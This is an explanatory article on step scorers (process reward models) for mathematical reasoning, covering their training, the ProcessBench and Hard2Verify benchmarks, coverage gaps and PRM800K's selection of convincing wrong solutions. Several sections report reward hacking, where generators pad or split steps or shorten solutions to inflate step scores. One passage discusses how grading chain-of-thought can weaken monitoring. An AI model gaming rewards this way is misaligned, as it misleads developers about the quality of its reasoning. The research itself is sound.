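# Widening the coverage of process supervision data through targeted collection

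## What is a step scorer, and what does it mean for its training data to have gaps?

A language model that solves a mathematics problem usually writes its working as a series of short steps before it gives an answer. Process supervision labels each step right or wrong and trains a second model to predict these labels on new solutions, whereas outcome supervision grades only the answer. The second model is called a step scorer, or a process reward model (PRM) in the literature, and the language model that writes the solutions is called the generator.

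A step scorer learns from labelled examples and tends to be reliable only on reasoning that resembles them. Several research groups have therefore stopped using whatever solutions a generator produces, and instead choose or create examples of reasoning that the data covers poorly. Most of this work concerns mathematics, where a program can check the final answer.

### From a worked solution to a trained scorer

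Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, illustrated their labelling tool with a piece of school algebra. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. What is the numerator? The answer is 14. Here is an attempt with an invented slip in it:

1. Let the numerator be x, so the denominator is 3x − 7.
2. Then x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
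3. Cross-multiplying gives 5x = 2(3x − 7).
4. Expanding the bracket gives 5x = 6x − 7.
5. So x = 7.

Step 4 should read 5x = 6x − 14. It is the first error, meaning the earliest step that is wrong given its prefix, which is the problem and all the steps before it. Step 5 applies valid algebra to the incorrect equation from step 4.

For each step, the scorer takes the prefix and the step and returns a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the step is correct. Developers usually build it from an existing language model. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, describe the usual recipe: remove the layer that predicts the next word, put a two-way classifier in its place, and read the classifier's output only at the end of each step. Training then minimises the binary cross-entropy loss,

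$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big],$$

where n is the number of labelled steps, y_i is 1 if step i is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and p_i is the scorer's output for that step.

Suppose the scorer gives the first four steps above 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.30, for a loss of about 0.11. If it had given the faulty fourth step 0.95 instead, the loss would have been about 0.77, nearly all of it from that step. A confident mistake by the scorer therefore produces a strong correction, but only if the training set includes a solution containing the faulty step.

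The sum excludes step 5 because labellers conventionally stop at the first error. This solution therefore has the labels 1, 1, 1, 0 and no label for its last step. *PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the main reason for this convention. After a mistake, a step can follow valid rules and still be part of a wrong path, so its correctness is debatable. Lightman and colleagues also stopped at the first error to keep the comparison with outcome supervision simple and the human labelling effort similar. When the answer can't be easily checked, a person judging whether a solution is right has to look for its first mistake anyway.

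Under this convention, the loss summed over the steps, rather than averaged, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the scorer assigns to the true position of the first error. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) write the training objective in this form in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. In the example, this probability is 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.70, or about 0.63.

If labels end at the first error, however, no labelled step comes after a mistake, so the scorer gets no direct evidence about how to score steps that do. A generator that goes back and corrects its mistakes routinely produces such steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reported that a model trained by reinforcement learning on final answers came to re-examine its own earlier steps, and that its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly during training.

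### Uses

The simplest use of a step scorer is best-of-N, which means sampling N solutions to a problem and keeping the one the scorer ranks highest. To get one number per solution, Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores, which gives the estimated probability that every step is correct. The product is slightly biased towards short solutions, since five steps at 0.95 each come to 0.77 and fifteen come to 0.46. Using the lowest step score instead made little difference. With 1,860 candidates per problem, choosing by the product gave the right answer on 78.2% of 500 held-out problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and choosing by the lowest score did so on 77.6%.

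A scorer can also guide a search before the solution is finished. In beam search, the generator proposes several continuations, the scorer rates them, and the search continues from only the best few. In reinforcement learning, the step scores become part of the reward used to update the generator. Developers also use scorers to filter model-written solutions before training on them.

These uses test a scorer much more severely than a random sample of solutions would. If the generator makes an error in 1 of 10,000 solutions and the scorer rates those solutions above every correct one, the error hardly matters on a single sample. But with 1,860 candidates per problem, at least one contains the error on about 17% of problems (if it is equally likely on all of them), and best-of-N then picks that one. Reinforcement learning amplifies such errors, because each update makes highly scored text more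 frequent. A generator may, for example, get rewarded for padding its work with correct but needless steps. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Gadetsky and colleagues found that a scorer trained on ground-truth labels was prone to it.

### ProcessBench and its F1

Best-of-N accuracy is an indirect measure of a scorer, since it depends heavily on the generator that supplies the candidates. Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench to test error-finding on its own. It holds 3,400 solutions to problems from GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic), MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, the last two largely at olympiad level. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. For each one, the scorer must identify the earliest wrong step or mark the whole solution correct. A common rule is to treat the first step that scores below 0.5 as the first error.

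ProcessBench's main metric, F1, is the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), of two accuracies: a, the share of flawed solutions in which the scorer locates the error at exactly the right step, and b, the share of fully correct solutions that it passes as correct. A scorer that approves everything gets 0% on flawed solutions, 100% on correct ones and an F1 of 0. A scorer with accuracies of 90% and 50% gets an F1 of about 64, below the plain average of 70, because the harmonic mean is closer to the lower figure. Papers usually report the average F1 over the four sources.

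Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics labeled the solutions. Three of them had to agree on the same step, with up to five consulted, and Zheng and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of solutions that didn't reach this agreement. They acknowledge that this may have removed particularly challenging problems. A good F1 is therefore evidence that a scorer can find errors experts agree on, in solutions written by twelve particular models from 2024 or before.

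The same labels give a reason to score steps rather than only final answers. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the experts found a faulty step in 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. At least for these models, a correct answer to a hard problem is weak evidence that the reasoning was correct.

### Step scoring in 2026

Step scoring suffered a well-known setback in January 2025, when DeepSeek-AI declined to use learned reward models to train R1's reasoning, whether they scored final answers or individual steps. It cited reward hacking and the resources needed to retrain them, and used rule-based checks of the answer and format instead. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the team had tried step scorers early on and dropped them, partly because steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to judge.

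Step scorers remain an active research subject as of 2026. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025, since updated with work from 2026) concludes that step scorers often beat outcome-only models at selecting solutions and at search when reliable step labels exist, but that their advantage in training generators with reinforcement learning is less clear.

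Developers have a separate reason to be careful about grading a model's reasoning during training. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that a model's written reasoning may reveal things that training discourages in its outputs, such as an intent to misbehave, and that an automated monitor can flag them. Rewarding the reasoning directly could make this monitoring less reliable. OpenAI disclosed that automated graders had scored the written reasoning in some of the reinforcement learning for recent models, which it treated as an accident. Redwood Research discusses the disclosure in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. This concern doesn't rule out a scorer that only ranks finished solutions, because ranking alone does not change the generator.

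### Coverage, density and support

Liu and colleagues call coverage the first challenge in building data for step scorers, because the data must include the varied intermediate states in which reasoning can branch, succeed or fail. Coverage is how well the labelled pairs of prefix and step represent the pairs that the scorer will receive in use. The definition includes the prefix because whether a step is correct depends on what precedes it. For example, "So x = 7" is right after 5x = 6x − 7 but wrong after 5x = 6x − 14. A dataset may therefore contain a step many times without including it in a setting where it is wrong.

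A gap is a kind of pair with too few labelled examples for the scorer to judge it reliably. No dataset can contain every pair, but a trained scorer generalises to some extent, so it doesn't need to see them all. How many examples are enough, and how similar two pairs must be for labels on one to help the scorer judge the other, are empirical questions. Whether there is a gap also depends on how the scorer is used. Data that covers a generator's ordinary solutions may not cover well the ones that best-of-N selects or that appear late in reinforcement learning.

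Training data can have gaps in density or in support, and the remedies differ. Density is how often a collection method produces a given kind of prefix or step. Support is the set of prefixes and steps the method can produce at all.

Lightman and colleagues trained their scorer on PRM800K, a dataset of labels for about 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. If a team drew 75,000 solutions at random, the error from the earlier example, which appears in 1 of 10,000 solutions, would turn up about 7 times. Sampling costs far less than human labelling, so the team could first generate a larger pool of unlabelled solutions and choose which ones to label. With 1,000 solutions to each of 12,000 problems, the pool would hold 12 million solutions, about 1,200 of them containing the error. A perfect selection rule would send all 1,200 to the labellers. These solutions would then make up 1.6% of the 75,000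 labelled instead of 0.01%, a 160-fold increase at the same labelling cost. A rule unrelated to the error would leave the count at about 7, and the team would have to measure how far above that a real rule raises it.

An error that the generator never writes is absent from both the 75,000 and the 12 million. If q is the frequency of some kind of pair in the pool, selection multiplies q by a weight and then rescales the frequencies so that they add up to one. If q is zero, it stays zero however large the weight is.

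A language model sampled at random gives almost any string of text some tiny probability, so "never" here means too rarely to expect even one example in the pool. An error with a frequency of one in a billion has an expected count of 0.012 in a pool of 12 million, so it lies outside the support for that pool, even if a much larger pool might contain it. The support also depends on the generator. Lightman and colleagues labelled solutions from a single generator, and a different or stronger model may take routes and make mistakes that the first would practically never write.

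Automatic methods such as Monte Carlo labelling, which estimates a step's correctness from how often sampled continuations reach the known answer, make each label cheaper but do not change which pairs are available to label. Four approaches change the pairs themselves. Selection picks the solutions from a pool that seem most worth labelling, such as wrong ones that the current scorer rates highly or ones on which its predictions are uncertain. Search grows a tree of partial solutions and samples more from chosen branches, which can raise the share of prefixes that ordinary sampling seldom reaches. Insertion uses a rule or a model to put a mistake into a correct solution. It can add errors that the generator does not make by itself, but only those that the rule or model can produce. An adversary is a model trained to write faulty steps that the scorer accepts, so its output shifts towards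 the scorer's current weaknesses without anyone having to list them first.

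## Where do step scorers fail, and is missing data the reason?

Selection, search, insertion and adversaries all supply prefix-step pairs that a training set lacks. They help only if the scorer fails because those pairs are missing. It may instead fail because its labels are wrong, because the underlying model is too weak to follow the mathematics however many examples it has seen, or because a generator is training against the scorer and amplifying its rare misjudgements.

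Collecting more data of the right kind directly fixes only the failures caused by gaps in the scorer's training data. If the labels are wrong, labelling more solutions by the same method adds more wrong labels. If the scorer is too weak, it needs a better base model or more computation per judgement, although extra examples may help a little. If a generator is training against the scorer, adding examples of one exploit doesn't stop the generator from finding another, but developers can change how scores are converted into reward.

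These causes often occur together, and any of them can produce the same low score. An experiment that separates them has to change one and hold the rest fixed, for example by relabelling the same solutions or by giving the same model more time to reason. Few of the documented failures have been tested this way, and all the ones below concern mathematics.

### Olympiad proofs by stronger models

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a step scorer from Alibaba's Qwen team, has an F1 of 78.3 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a scorer can find the first error. On the same task in *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which uses newer and harder material, its F1 fell to 37.3.

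Pandit and colleagues took 80 problems, all made public in 2024 or later, from ten competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, then among the strongest models available, each wrote one solution per problem. After the researchers removed degenerate outputs and solutions with a few long, dense steps, 200 solutions with 1,860 steps remained. Of these, 78.5% answer open-ended questions such as proofs, which have no short answer to check, compared with 10.3% in ProcessBench.

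Fifty-two annotators labelled the steps with the official solutions at hand, and 35 of them had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Each solution went through one round of grading, which took 90 minutes on average, and three rounds of review. A step counted as correct only if it was true and properly justified, and any step that built on an earlier mistake counted as wrong even if its own logic was sound. If a proof left out a whole case, the annotators marked its last step as the error, because no single written step contained the omission.

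The F1 of 37.3 combines two accuracies. The Qwen scorer passed 55.6% of the fully correct solutions and located the first error in 28.0% of the flawed ones. These percentages match 10 of 18 correct solutions and 23 of 82 flawed ones, so the result apparently rests on 100 of the 200 solutions. With a sample this small, sampling error alone means the true rate for locating first errors could be anywhere from about 20% to 39%. The drop is still far too large for sampling error to explain. Even if the scorer had passed every correct solution, its F1 would have been only about 44.

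The scorer rejected 78% of flawed solutions by marking at least one step wrong, but usually not the step where the error began. It also rejected 44% of correct solutions, so some of its rejections of flawed ones were probably luck. A badly placed cut-off between right and wrong is unlikely to explain these errors, because Pandit and colleagues tuned the cut-off on 100 solutions from the benchmark itself.

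The scorer's training data can't contain solutions from any of the three generators, because the Qwen team published the scorer in January 2025, before any of them was released. It is harder to establish whether this gap caused the drop, because the difficulty of the problems, the form of the answers, the generators and the standard for a correct step all changed at the same time. The generator probably matters, since errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, were the easiest to catch.

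General language models that were only prompted to act as critics also scored lower. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 on ProcessBench to 2.5 because it found almost no errors in any solution, while GPT-5 scored 69.7. The prompted models ranked roughly by their ability to solve hard problems. Pandit and colleagues suggest that a model may need some minimum problem-solving ability to check solutions at all.

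They also tested gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model that writes out its reasoning before it judges the steps. When it had to label every step, its F1 rose from 61.5 at the lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at the highest. Its weights and training data were the same at both settings, so many of its errors at the low setting came from too little computation. A majority vote over many short judgements by the smaller gpt-oss-20B brought almost no improvement.

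A conventional step scorer has no such setting, because it computes each score in a single pass. So although the experiment is good evidence that these proofs take a lot of computation to check, it doesn't measure how much this contributed to the Qwen scorer's drop.

The effect of difficulty is easier to isolate within ProcessBench, because its four problem sources share the same twelve generators and labelling standard. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter scorer trained on PRM800K had an F1 of 68.2 on GSM8K, 62.6 on MATH, 50.7 on OlympiadBench and 44.3 on Omni-MATH. All the problems in PRM800K come from MATH, yet the scorer did better on GSM8K's grade-school arithmetic than on MATH. Distance from the training data therefore can't be the whole explanation, and difficulty evidently matters too.

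Hard2Verify's strict standard may explain another part of the drop. Pandit and colleagues found that ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B repeatedly passed claims with too little support. In one case, it accepted a step where Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only one input. If a scorer's training labels treat such steps as correct, adding more proofs labeled the same way will not help. Hard2Verify therefore provides evidence that missing inputs and a weak scorer contribute to the drop. Mismatched labels may also contribute, but the results don't show how much of the drop is due to each cause.

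### Reasoning that corrects itself

Labels that stop at the first error leave out any later correction. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, compared how scorers handle solutions with and without such corrections. They built two sets of solutions, all with the right final answer. In one set every step is correct, and in the other each solution contains mistakes that it later corrects. Accuracy is the share of solutions the scorer judges correct.

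| Scorer | Every step correct | Mistake later corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 0.93 | 0.59 |

A scorer that accepted everything would get 1.00 on both sets, so the test detects only unjustified rejections. The Qwen scorer's small drop may reflect leniency more than skill. Yang and colleagues also tested the scorers on individual steps, using 800 long solutions from one generator. Of the steps that the Qwen scorer accepted, 37% were wrong. Math-Shepherd and Skywork were too strict, accepting only 38% and 35% of the correct steps.

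Some rejections in the second set also occur without any mistake about a step. These solutions do contain wrong steps, so a rule that multiplies the step scores or takes the lowest one would reject them even if every score were perfect. Preventing those rejections requires changing how the scores are combined, whatever the training data contains.

Yang and colleagues wrote rules to supply the missing labels for steps after an error. The rules count a step as wrong if it builds on the mistake, and as right if it corrects the mistake or begins a sound new approach. A reasoning model applied them to produce 1.7 million training samples. A 7-billion-parameter scorer trained on these samples, choosing among 64 candidates per problem, picked a right answer for 81.6% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 77.8% for the best existing scorer in the comparison.

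This scorer differs from the others in its problems, solutions and labels, so we can't tell from the result which difference helped. In a narrower experiment, Yang and colleagues removed only their labels for steps after the first error and retrained the scorer. With 64 candidates, accuracy on MATH was 78.0% with the shortened labels and 79.2% with the full ones. On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, it was 20.0% and 23.3% respectively, a difference of one problem.

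They then added solutions to the shortened set until it had as many labels as the full one. Accuracy returned to 79.2% on MATH and was 16.7% on AIME. So on MATH, labels after the first error helped only slightly more in choosing among finished solutions than an equal number of other labels did. The 30 AIME problems are too few to show whether the same is true there. But choosing a finished solution doesn't require accurate scores for each step, so these labels might help more in a search that relies on scores in the middle of a solution.

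Another comparison changed only the labels on the same solutions. With 64 candidates on MATH, labels from the reasoning model gave 78.6% and Monte Carlo labels gave 76.0%. Errors in the Monte Carlo labels are a likely reason for the gap, since a rollout that corrects an earlier mistake can make a wrong step look right. The gap is about twice as large as the one from cutting off the labels, but both are small enough that another training run could change which is larger.

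Yang and colleagues also trained the same 14-billion-parameter base model on different datasets and tested it on OlympiadBench. Their new dataset gave 53.6%, PRM800K gave 50.2% and the Math-Shepherd data gave 45.5%. Since the base model was the same, the spread must come from the data. But the datasets differ in labels as well as inputs. Solutions in the new dataset are also longer, and they come from the generator that supplied the candidates in most of the tests. The self-correction results are good evidence that the data causes the failures, but they don't separate the effect of missing inputs from that of wrong labels.

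### Padding, reordering and confident wording

Scores can also change when only the presentation of the mathematics differs. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3-70B write five solutions to each of 1,000 problems. In half of the solutions, the model then inserted an error near the middle. After filtering, 4,687 solutions remained.

Shihab and colleagues altered these solutions in ways meant to leave their correctness unchanged. They padded them with steps that restate or recheck earlier work, reordered steps that don't depend on one another, or added phrases such as "clearly" and "by definition". For each change, they measured how far the correlation between a solution's score and its correctness fell, and what share of solutions rose in score by more than 10%. The table gives the two measures in that order.

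| Scorer | Correlation before | Padded | Reordered | Confident wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128; 22.4% | 0.152; 32.8% | 0.011; 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.434 | 0.089; 47.6% | 0.035; 21.5% | 0.015; 13.9% |
| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.048; 11.8% | 0.115; 30.2% | 0.020; 9.5% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.395 | 0.093; 38.8% | 0.049; 15.1% | 0.010; 8.1% |

A fifth scorer, from the RLHFlow project, started with a correlation of only 0.10, so its correlation had little room to fall. Confident wording had a small effect on every scorer. Padding and reordering had much larger effects, and which of the two was worse depended on the scorer.

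Part of the padding effect is arithmetic. Suppose a solution's score is the average of its step scores. If it has k steps with average score r, and someone adds m steps with average score r′, its score changes by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(r' - r).$$

The faulty algebra solution from the introduction had scores of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.30 for its first four steps, an average of 0.80. Adding four restatements at 0.98 each would raise the average to 0.89, though the error is still there. The new steps' high scores are right, because each restatement is correct. The developer could fix this without new training data by multiplying the step scores instead, so that padding would lower the result from about 0.27 to 0.25.

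Averaging doesn't fully explain the problem. When Shihab and colleagues padded the solutions, Math-Shepherd's average score fell slightly and its scores became less informative about correctness. Inserting neutral filler reduced their correlation with correctness by only 0.012, so unfamiliar text alone doesn't cause the problem.

Missing data more plausibly explains failures on reordered solutions. Reordering keeps the number of steps the same but changes what comes before many of them, and training solutions rarely present the same argument in several orders. A scorer may therefore learn to associate correctness with a step's position. Collecting solutions that present the same steps in different orders would address this directly.

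Some of the fall in correlation under reordering may be justified, though. Three annotators checked 500 altered solutions and found that 11.3% of the reordered ones were no longer valid. Shihab and colleagues removed the invalid cases they identified, but the check covered only a sample, so some invalid solutions probably remained, and a lower score is correct for those. Invalid solutions can't explain why 32.8% of Math-Shepherd's scores rose by more than 10% after reordering.

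The five scorers differ in their base models, training data and labels, so comparing them can't identify the cause of any one weakness. Retraining one scorer on padded or reordered solutions would come closer to identifying it, but none of the defences that Shihab and colleagues tried changes the scorer's training. Scorers may fail on reordered solutions because their training data lacks them, but this is unproven. Their failures on padded solutions have been shown to come partly from how step scores are combined.

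### Reinforcement learning against a scorer

Generators can learn to pad their solutions when step scores form part of their reward. Rahman and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter generator against a scorer that writes out its verdicts. When the reward included the share of steps that the scorer marked correct, the generator split simple operations into smaller and smaller steps. One problem took it 19 steps early in training and 39 later. When the reward instead divided each step's credit by the number of steps, the generator put whole solutions into a single step.

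Much of this would have happened even with a perfect scorer. A solution with one wrong step out of five has 80% of its steps correct. If the generator splits the four correct steps into 19 and leaves the error in one, the share of correct steps rises to 95%. Dividing credit by the number of steps also rewards short solutions, regardless of how well the scorer judges them.

The scorer also made real mistakes. As solutions grew longer, it marked few of their steps wrong, which further increased the reward for padding. Long solutions may have been scarce in its training data or too hard for it to follow, and the experiment does not separate these explanations. The outcome depended heavily on how Rahman and colleagues used the scorer. When they rewarded only its final verdict on the whole solution and enforced a fixed answer format, the generator averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks,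 compared with 43.9% when they trained it by checking its answers against the known ones.

In *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025), step scores pushed an 8-billion-parameter model towards shorter, more cautious solutions to mathematics problems containing images. Two forms of reward added step scores to the usual check of the answer. Under both, the model's responses came to have fewer steps, and its accuracy on 500 test problems was lower than with training on answers alone.

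The paper traces this to a bias in the scorer's training labels. Continuations written after a first error rarely reach the right answer, so late steps get negative labels more often and the scorer learns to give them lower scores. The generator then scores higher by writing less and relying on simple patterns in the problem. This account is plausible, but no run with corrected labels tests it.

During reinforcement learning, the same scorer stayed about as good at picking the best of several solutions, even though its raw scores made a poor reward. This is evidence against the idea that the generator had moved entirely outside the scorer's coverage. The researchers therefore kept the answer check as the main reward, but reduced that reward for correct answers when the step scores dropped sharply within the solution. A generator trained this way did better than one rewarded for answers alone.

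Both groups dealt with the drift by changing the reward rather than collecting data. New data could still help when a generator begins to write solutions unlike any the scorer has seen. But a fixed dataset covers only what the generator has written so far, and its solutions may change again in the next round of training. Rahman and colleagues propose updating the scorer alongside the generator, which would supply fresh examples as the reasoning changes, but they leave this to future work.

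## What is gained by labelling wrong solutions that the scorer finds convincing?

Human labels were the main cost of building PRM800K, and a scorer learns little from a label on a solution with an obvious error. Lightman and colleagues therefore looked for solutions that their best scorer so far rated highly but that reached a wrong answer. They called these solutions convincing, and most of the labels in PRM800K are on them.

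### Why these solutions are informative

If a solution's final answer is wrong, at least one of its steps must be wrong too. A scorer that rates the whole solution highly has therefore missed an error. An automatic check of the answer can reveal this before anyone reads the solution, and a labeller then finds the wrong step.

Suppose a wrong solution has ten steps and the scorer gives each of them 0.98. The solution's score is the product, about 0.82. A product of numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed the smallest of them, so in any wrong solution with this score, the scorer gave the wrong step at least 0.82. If the scorer instead gives one step 0.3 and the other nine 0.98, the product is 0.25 and the solution ranks lower. The step with the low score is probably the wrong one, so a label would mostly confirm the low score.

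A method that selects steps with uncertain scores, such as Duan and colleagues', would tend to skip the first of these solutions because that solution's scores are all close to 1.

The product's bias towards short solutions affects the selection too. Other things being equal, labellers will see fewer long ones.

### Ten rounds of labelling

Phase 1 of collection used a different procedure. Labellers judged several alternative next steps at each point in a solution, and they could write their own if all the alternatives were bad. Many of the alternatives were repetitive, and labellers spent a lot of time on long, uninteresting solutions. This phase produced about 40,000 labels, or 5% of the dataset.

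In phase 2, the generator wrote whole solutions in advance and labellers read each one up to its first wrong step. The labellers had the right final answer but no worked solution, so that they would not favour one route to it. In each of ten rounds, Lightman and colleagues sampled several solutions per problem, ranked them with the current scorer, and sent the highest-scoring wrong ones to the labellers. They retrained the scorer on the latest data between rounds. Once a scorer learns to catch some kind of error, solutions with that error score lower, so in principle the labellers can concentrate in the next round on errors the scorer still misses.

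The change of procedure reversed the balance of the data.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions with a right final answer | 85.1% | 13.2% |
| Steps labelled correct | 58.6% | 74.1% |

The share of correct steps rose even though most of the solutions were now wrong. A wrong solution can contain many correct steps before its first error, and the labellers stopped at that error. Most of the correct steps the scorer received therefore came from solutions that later went wrong.

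### The 2.6-fold estimate

The benefit of selecting convincing wrong solutions can't be measured from PRM800K alone, because there is no comparable dataset of randomly chosen solutions. Collecting one would have cost too much, so Lightman and colleagues ran a simulation. They used smaller models, pretrained with roughly 200 times less computation than GPT-4, and replaced the human labellers with the large scorer they had trained on PRM800K.

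The researchers first trained a small scorer, the selector, on one solution per problem, and used it to rate 1,000 solutions per problem. From these they chose N solutions for each problem. Eighty percent were the most convincing solutions with wrong answers, and the other 20% were the most convincing of the rest, right or wrong. The large scorer then labelled the steps in each solution up to the first one it classified as wrong. Because it was slightly biased towards approving steps, the researchers counted a step as wrong if the large scorer gave it more than a 20% chance of being wrong.

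Lightman and colleagues trained small scorers on these sets and on randomly chosen solutions with the same kind of labels, then compared how often each scorer picked a right answer from 500 candidates. They estimated from the slopes of lines fitted to the results that choosing solutions this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random.

The estimate counts only labelled solutions, not the computation needed to write and rate 1,000 candidates per problem. That computation is small compared with the effort of human labelling, but it matters more if a model does the labelling. The gain also depends on how large the pool is compared with the number of labels. At N = 200, the largest set Lightman and colleagues tried, the scorer's performance fell slightly below the trend. They suggest that 200 out of 1,000 is too large a share of the pool, which limits the diversity of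 the selected solutions.

Arithmetic supports this explanation. At N = 200, the rule requires 160 wrong answers per problem. If the generator solves a problem in 80% of its attempts, the pool has only about 200 wrong answers to that problem, so the rule selects most of them, whether or not the scorer finds them convincing. At N = 1,000, it would select the entire pool, and selection would have no effect. A larger pool should therefore preserve the advantage at larger values of N, but the experiment did not vary the pool's size.

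Random sets of solutions seem to contain a lot of repetition. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that scorers for problems with images got only mildly worse when most of their training solutions were randomly discarded, and that a well-chosen 10% could match the full set. But the selection method needs solutions that already have Monte Carlo labels, so it saves training time rather than labelling.

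The evidence is weakest on retraining. When Lightman and colleagues retrained the small selector between rounds of collection, the process became unstable for reasons they could not diagnose, and the resulting scorers were no better than those from a selector trained once. They still expected some form of retraining to help, but said they had no concrete evidence for this. All ten rounds of phase 2 relied on retraining. The 2.6-fold estimate therefore supports using a fixed selector to choose convincing wrong answers, but provides little evidence about whether later rounds uncover errors that earlier ones missed.

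Using a scorer as the labeller also hides the most deceptive errors. If a wrong solution misleads both the selector and the large scorer, every step gets a positive label, and the small scorer is trained to accept the error as correct. A human labeller who knows that the answer is wrong would keep looking for the error, so the estimate may understate the value of human labels on such solutions.

Some errors still misled the large scorer after all ten rounds. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to hers. The task is to find the chance that the two bags end up with the same contents. The generator counted five favourable outcomes out of 30, one for each colour, and the scorer accepted this count. But Bob's bag has two balls of the colour Alice moved, and he can return either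 one, so there are ten favourable outcomes and the chance is 1/3.

### Evidence on coverage

Selecting convincing wrong solutions from a pool raises their share of the labelled data, but it can't add errors that the pool lacks. In the small-scale experiment, one generator produced both the training pool and the test candidates, and all the problems came from MATH. The result shows that selection helps a scorer learn faster about that generator's solutions. A different test is needed to show whether it also helps with unfamiliar reasoning.

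Lightman and colleagues tested their large step scorer on new material, using 234 questions (224 according to the paper's text) from recent Advanced Placement exams in calculus, chemistry and physics and from the AMC mathematics competitions. Choosing among 100 candidate solutions per question, the step scorer picked one with the right answer for 72.9% of the questions. An outcome scorer, which judges only whole solutions, was right for 63.8%, and taking the most common answer was right for 61.3%.

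So a scorer trained on MATH can still work after some change of subject. The test doesn't show that selection was the reason, because it included no step scorer trained on randomly chosen solutions. The outcome scorer was trained on random solutions, but it also used a different kind of label and a much larger training set. The questions were new, but the solutions still came from the team's own generator.

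Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, found PRM800K "largely ineffective" for scoring solutions by Google's PaLM 2. Even best-of-N could exploit a scorer trained on it. They suspected that PaLM 2's solutions differed too much from the GPT-4 solutions in the dataset, and switched to Monte Carlo labels on PaLM 2's own solutions. Their explanation fits the way PRM800K selects its data, since an error that looks convincing in GPT-4's writing may be rare in another model's. But the switch doesn't test this explanation, because it changed both the solutions and the labels.

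A more recent result is more favourable to the dataset. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on PRM800K. This small model writes out its reasoning before judging each step. Its F1 on ProcessBench rose from 74.3 to 83.0, although PRM800K contains no solutions from the twelve models used to generate that benchmark. On Hard2Verify, which has solutions by much stronger models, its balanced accuracy at telling correct solutions from flawed ones rose from 37.1% to 63.1%. The starting score was below the 50% expected by chance, probably because malformed answers count as wrong, so part of the gain may come from learning the answer format.

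The improvement nearly disappeared when the same model had to choose among proofs. On 30 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, it picked a correct proof from 16 candidates 33.2% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice. It accepted about 79% of the proofs, though human graders had marked only 30% as correct. A model trained in the same way on machine-checked proofs did a little better, at 35.9%.

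PRM800K evidently transfers to some other generators, but only weakly to olympiad proofs. None of these experiments compares selected solutions with random ones, so evidence that selection itself widens coverage is still missing.

### Dependence on known answers

The method works only where someone can check a final answer. As Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues point out, a proof has no such answer. Its conclusion is usually stated in the question, so a convincing but faulty proof reaches the same conclusion as a sound one.

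Even when a reference answer exists, the check against it can be wrong. *TinyV* (2025) reports that rule-based checkers commonly reject correct responses during reinforcement learning. The reference answer can also be wrong. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, and found that 16 had incorrect or unphysical reference answers.

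Ranking by score concentrates these grading mistakes. For example, in a pool of 500 right and 500 wrong solutions, a checker that fails 2% of the right ones would mark 510 solutions wrong, 10 of which are right. If the scorer rates 80% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones highly, the convincing "wrong" answers would include 8 right solutions and 25 wrong ones, so 24% of them would be misgraded. If the scorer improves and rates only 1% of wrong solutions highly, the counts would be 8 and 5, and most of the labelling effort would go to solutions without an error. Grading errors account for some of the 13.2% of phase 2 solutions that had right answers, although the team also added correct solutions on purpose.

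If a correct solution is misgraded as wrong, a careful labeller would mark its steps as correct, which wastes effort but does no other harm. But a labeller who trusts the reference answer may find an error that isn't there. Yeadon and colleagues observed this when they gave seven language models sound solutions along with a false answer described as known to be correct. The share of solutions that the models flagged as flawed rose by 58 percentage points, and in 83% of the newly flagged cases the models blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning. Human labellers may be less suggestible, but models now do much of this labelling.

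### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

In the algebra example from the introduction, the solution expanded a bracket incorrectly and ended with x = 7. If its last step had instead read "So x = 14", a second error would have cancelled the first and made the final answer right. A search for wrong answers would then discard the solution, along with both errors.

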